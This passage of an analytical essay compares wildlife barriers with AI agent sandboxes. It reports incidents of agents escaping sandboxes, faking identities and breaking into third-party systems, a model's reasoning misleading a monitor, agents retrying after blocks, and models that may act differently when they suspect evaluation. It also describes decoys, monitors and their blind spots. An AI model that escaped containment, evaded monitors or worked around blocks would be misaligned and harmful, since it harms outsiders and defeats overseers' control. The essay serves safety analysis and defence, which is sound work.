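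The AI incidents mostly show what happens without a second layer. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. IST finds that in all the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, developers or testers had disabled some safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some path to the internet. A developer could therefore have several layers of defense but only one working during the riskiest tests.

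Anthropic's monitors are the best AI example of why layers should differ. Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor the rest of the transcript, the rate rose to about 50%. In the research model's incident, by contrast, the monitor raised the alarm because the model had written about the harm it had caused, and would probably have missed the incident without that reasoning.

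Running the monitor both ways would therefore have caught both incidents. There were only two, and Anthropic already knew what it was looking for. But the extra check adds little work, since it uses a transcript the developer already has.

Decoys are a different kind of layer. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes planting false data, such as a fake password, where an agent has no reason to be. If the decoy turns up in a request to the model, the system blocks the request. Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (2026) reports that researchers replayed 1,753 test sessions from deliberately weak sandboxes. Agents had got out in 1,294 of them, and decoys would have interrupted 1,209 of those (93%).

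A decoy, like a tracking tunnel inside a fence, can reveal an intruder whatever route it took, so it is one of the few defences here that should work against a new way out. But the 93% figure is probably optimistic for agents that learn. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after the first block, and Pogorelec quotes a warning from Anthropic that agents may try to work around the resulting errors. Even without such adaptation, decoys missed 85 breaches, almost 7%.

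The weak sandboxes in these tests ran inside a stronger one with no internet access. This lets researchers study breaches of the inner sandbox without putting outsiders at risk, much as Day and MacGibbon used pens to watch stoats get past a fence before any birds depended on it.

### Designs that survive poor building

Faulty building, upkeep and setup caused most of the fence incursions with a known route, and all four of Anthropic's incidents. This is good evidence that designs need to tolerate mistakes, but there is much less evidence that tolerant designs solve the problem. That evidence comes mainly from the laboratory comparison of a carefully built and a poorly built bulge barrier for snakes. The moulded concrete wall, which should depend least on workmanship at the site, did well in tests but has no field record among these cases.

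Software designers can make a sandbox tolerant of mistakes by blocking connections unless somebody deliberately opens them. If somebody forgets a setup step, the agent then stays offline instead of being left with internet access. Anthropic now wants cybersecurity tests to run without internet access by default, with only a connection to the model itself, and wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. It has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

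Closing connections by default is safer, but it could increase attempts to get round the barrier, because an agent that can't reach its intended target may look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic deals with this in its rules by asking testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable before they run it. The two rules work best together, because a manager who only closed connections might see more probing and wrongly conclude that the agents had become more dangerous.

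Anthropic's sandboxes provide some evidence that setup errors remain more common than new routes. Automated monitors searched recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. They found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. The monitors could have missed an unfamiliar kind of breach, so the evidence that no model broke through is weaker than the evidence that models used misconfigurations.

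Some people in the industry think developers should have planned for such errors. Robert Costello, an executive at the technology company Merlin Group, told Axios that he would expect leading AI companies to be "setting the standard for designing systems that assume human error".

### Gates and the traffic through them

Openings caused problems at nearly every kind of barrier that had them, including the gate at Area 50 and the canal near Chicago. The principle of having few gates is well supported, although Chicago is the only site where researchers measured in detail how traffic helped the target get through.

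OpenAI's agents also got out through a service that their sandbox needed for ordinary work. Removing such services is safer than guarding them. Anthropic says it has retired some shared internal services as part of a wider security effort, and for the one remaining connection, it asks testers to keep the keys outside the sandbox.

Researchers who tested carp one at a time in still water learned a lot about the fish but could not see the effect of barges. Developers can make a similar mistake by testing one agent at a time. A trial with a single agent could not have revealed that OpenAI's agents would exchange messages. Anthropic says it is adapting its tests to include several agents, tasks that are impossible as specified, and runs lasting thousands of turns.

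Every useful sandbox needs at least one gate, because somebody has to read the agent's answers or use its code. That person is a gate too. In AISI's most serious case, a human reviewer kept the malicious code out. A designer who lists only the network connections as gates would miss that reviewer.

### Trials that could reveal something new

The pole trial on Guam and the fence trials in New Zealand both revealed ways of crossing that nobody would have listed beforehand. They used wild-caught animals with a strong reason to cross, and filmed them over long sessions. Nobody has compared barriers built after such trials with similar barriers built without them, so it's hard to tell how much the trials reduce later breaches. They are still the best way anyone has found to document new behaviour before it does harm.

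Anthropic recommends something similar for sandboxes. Before an evaluation, testers should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to get out, under close human supervision. If it succeeds, it should stop and report this. The trial should have no internet access and should ideally run inside a second sandbox. Anthropic advises testing at length beforehand because evaluations may involve thousands of runs.

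Telling an agent to escape its sandbox tests its ability rather than its inclination, because the instruction supplies the motivation. Siren, an Anthropic test, measures inclination by giving agents routine tasks and putting something helpful outside the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) explain in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that the sandboxes are intentionally weak so that researchers can see what models do when they can get out. Developers need both kinds of test, because an agent that is able but not inclined to escape may behave differently on a harder task, and one that is inclined to escape may have a successor capable of doing it.

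Watching how an agent fails can provide an early warning. The breach count is zero whether an agent never looks for a way out, looks and gives up, or nearly succeeds. Transcripts show which of these happened, just as film from the pen showed which snakes nosed at the base of the pipe and which climbed it.

### Are newer models less willing to cross boundaries?

In Anthropic's tests, newer Claude models cross boundaries much less often than Mythos 5. The table shows four measures from 2026, with dashes where a comparable figure is missing.

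| Test and what it counts | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated cybersecurity incidents: at least one severely harmful action | 82% | 31% | 33% | — |
| Simulated coding tasks: attempted to cross the sandbox boundary | 59% | 15% | 0% | — |
| Weakened sandbox: used credentials or files from outside | 39% | — | — | 3.1% |
| Siren: used something outside without good justification | 25.8% | — | 12.7% | 0.6–1.6% |

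The first two rows come from Anthropic's investigation of its incidents. In the replicated scenarios, the only solution to a misconfigured exercise lay outside its stated scope. Severely harmful actions included faking an identity and breaking into a third party's system. Anthropic reports these rates out of 150 runs, which is too few to distinguish 31% from 33%, but the drop from 82% is far too large to be chance.

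*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the November release for which Anthropic reported the figures in the third row. The Siren figures come from *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, which gives a single range of 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Siren counts only unjustified use in this row, which may be why its figure for Mythos 5 is lower than the 39% above it.

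The newest models still reached outside their sandboxes, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios. Their safety has improved mainly in what they do with what they find there.

These percentages estimate how often a model misbehaves once it is in a difficult position, not how often it misbehaves in the real world. In the replicated scenarios, an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In Siren, researchers had weakened every sandbox and placed something tempting outside. Nobody knows how often ordinary work puts a model in such a position. If one task in 10,000 did, a 30% rate would mean three harmful runs in 100,000, and if one in a million did, it would mean three in 10 million.

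The models' beliefs are another complication. Anthropic found that in every harmful run in the replicated scenarios, the model thought something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it thought the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. A model that correctly believes it's in a simulation might take more care if it knew the systems were real, so the test could overstate the rate of harmful behaviour. It might also behave better than usual because it suspects an evaluation, so the test could understate the rate. cheema's objection about unmeasured effects applies here too.

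Mythos 5.1's rate is 0%, 12.7% or 33% depending on the test, so a customer who had seen only the 0% would have been badly misled. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

### What training can and can't do

Training probably explains part of the improvement. Anthropic uses tasks that it has made impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Early versions of these tasks existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but staff suspected that they made the model lazy. Employees preferred a version trained without them, which became Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's poor behaviour.

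A later experiment supports that view. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The scores come from 12 scenarios that Anthropic built to provoke this fault, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

Training can also make agents worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs (interval roughly 26% to 52%), while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This is the clearest evidence that what a developer rewards can change whether an agent attacks outsiders.

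Training should reduce the number of attempts to get past the barrier, as the traps around Orokonui do with stoats, but it doesn't strengthen the barrier itself. Training and isolation also fail for different reasons, so they work well together as layers of protection.

Instructions can reduce a model's attempts to reach outside its sandbox, with no retraining needed. According to 杨, these attempts fell by 68% to 96% when a model was told what kind of sandbox it was in, what the limits were, and that it should stop and report when it lacked permission. Anthropic then combined these instructions with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check of each action. Unjustified use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

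Those zeros are less conclusive than they look because the scenarios shared 26 sandboxes. If the roughly 1,700 scenarios each model faced were independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.2%. If behaviour depends mostly on the sandbox, 26 is the safer sample size, and the bound is 11%. The instructions are clearly worth adding, but the results don't justify neglecting the sandbox, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do.

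### Planning for incursions

The fences provide good evidence that managers should expect incursions. Removing intruders promptly can limit the harm, as it did with the mice at Rotokare but not with the stoats at Orokonui.

AI developers have less time to react than the staff who maintain wildlife fences. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 240 actions in the 90 minutes that Maungatautari's staff have to reach a damaged fence, and about 400 in the 2.5 hours that OpenAI needed to stop its agent in September. A person answering an alert is therefore too slow to be the main defence. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a human.

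Blocking single actions isn't always enough. Anthropic tested an automatic check from one of its products on the incident transcripts. The check would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but in reruns the model often tried something similar after a denial. The research model rarely continued its attack once blocked, but the check would have denied only 7% of its actions. If those denials fell at random, about 13 actions would get through before the first one. How well a check works can therefore depend heavily on whether the agent keeps trying after a denial. Ending the task after a clear violation is safer than letting the agent choose another action.

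Removing an agent is easier than removing a rat, because a developer can stop the run. But an agent can leave things behind, such as the messages and accounts that later agents used in AISI's tests, so a clean-up should cover what the agent created as well as the agent itself. No clean-up can recover data that has leaked or undo everything that malicious software did on someone else's computer.

### Measuring harm as well as breaches

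The plover studies and the deaths of young starlings outside Guam's nest boxes support measuring survival and breeding as well as how many nests hatch. There is much less evidence for this principle beyond nesting birds.

A count of breaches would leave out the AISI incident, and a message to a public chatbot would count the same as a break-in at another company. Developers need to count unauthorised actions and the resulting harm to outsiders, whether or not an agent crossed a barrier.

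Developers of AI agents should also check whether a fix has hidden a problem instead of solving it. Anthropic tries not to train models on their written reasoning, because it fears this would teach them to hide their real thinking. For the same reason, it modified the monitor it uses during training to avoid rewarding models for evading it. If alerts fell after training, the agents might be behaving better or they might have become harder to catch. The managers of Area 50 had a similar problem, since a smaller catch in the traps may mean fewer snakes or warier ones. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a separate measure, such as harm that outsiders report.

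### Can a box hold a capable agent?

Researchers were debating "boxing", or confining an AI, long before agents could break into computer systems. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) considers an AI that only answers questions. It concludes that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous, partly because it could influence the people who read its answers. *The AGI Containment Problem* (James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, 2016) surveys ways of containing an AI of unknown abilities and motives. It warns that a capable system might have reasons to tamper with its test environment or to persuade its operators to do something dangerous.

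Neither work proves that every box must fail. The stronger claim, that no box can hold a sufficiently capable agent, rests on the argument that the designer has to close every route, including ones nobody has thought of, while the agent needs to find only one. The lasso is a small example of this asymmetry. A more capable agent can search better, and a box that lets out anything useful always has at least one opening.

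The opposing view is that the known incidents were mostly ordinary security failures. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and experts interviewed by Axios blamed preventable weaknesses. The record so far supports this view. Of six well-described breaches (the four at Anthropic and the two large ones at OpenAI), five began with a setup error. But the four at Anthropic all came from one partner's environments, so the independent evidence is closer to two cases out of three. Isolation would also have stopped AISI's agents, but AISI wanted to learn what they could do with internet access.

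These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the agents of 2026 and the other is about agents of any ability. Correct isolation could prevent most current incidents and still fail against a later model. The important disagreement is over how soon that might happen and whether developers would notice in time.

Some evidence suggests they should not wait for a clear sign. OpenAI's later models got past an obstacle that earlier ones had given up on. Anthropic's engineers write that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths, often around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Finding such paths is undocumented behaviour in the sense used for animals. The engineers' account suggests that ordinary errors could become a smaller share of AI breaches as the models and the setup improve.

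Better models also help developers find flaws before an agent in a test does. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, says that each generation of Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. But he also says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities there. It still found plenty after several earlier rounds of searching. A sandbox that has survived attempts by one model may likewise contain flaws that only its successor can find.

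This argument would be easier to settle if developers published, for each new model, how many supervised attempts it made to leave a properly configured sandbox and how many succeeded. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3% per attempt. That bound would apply only to the model and sandbox tested, so a developer would have to repeat the trial whenever either changed.
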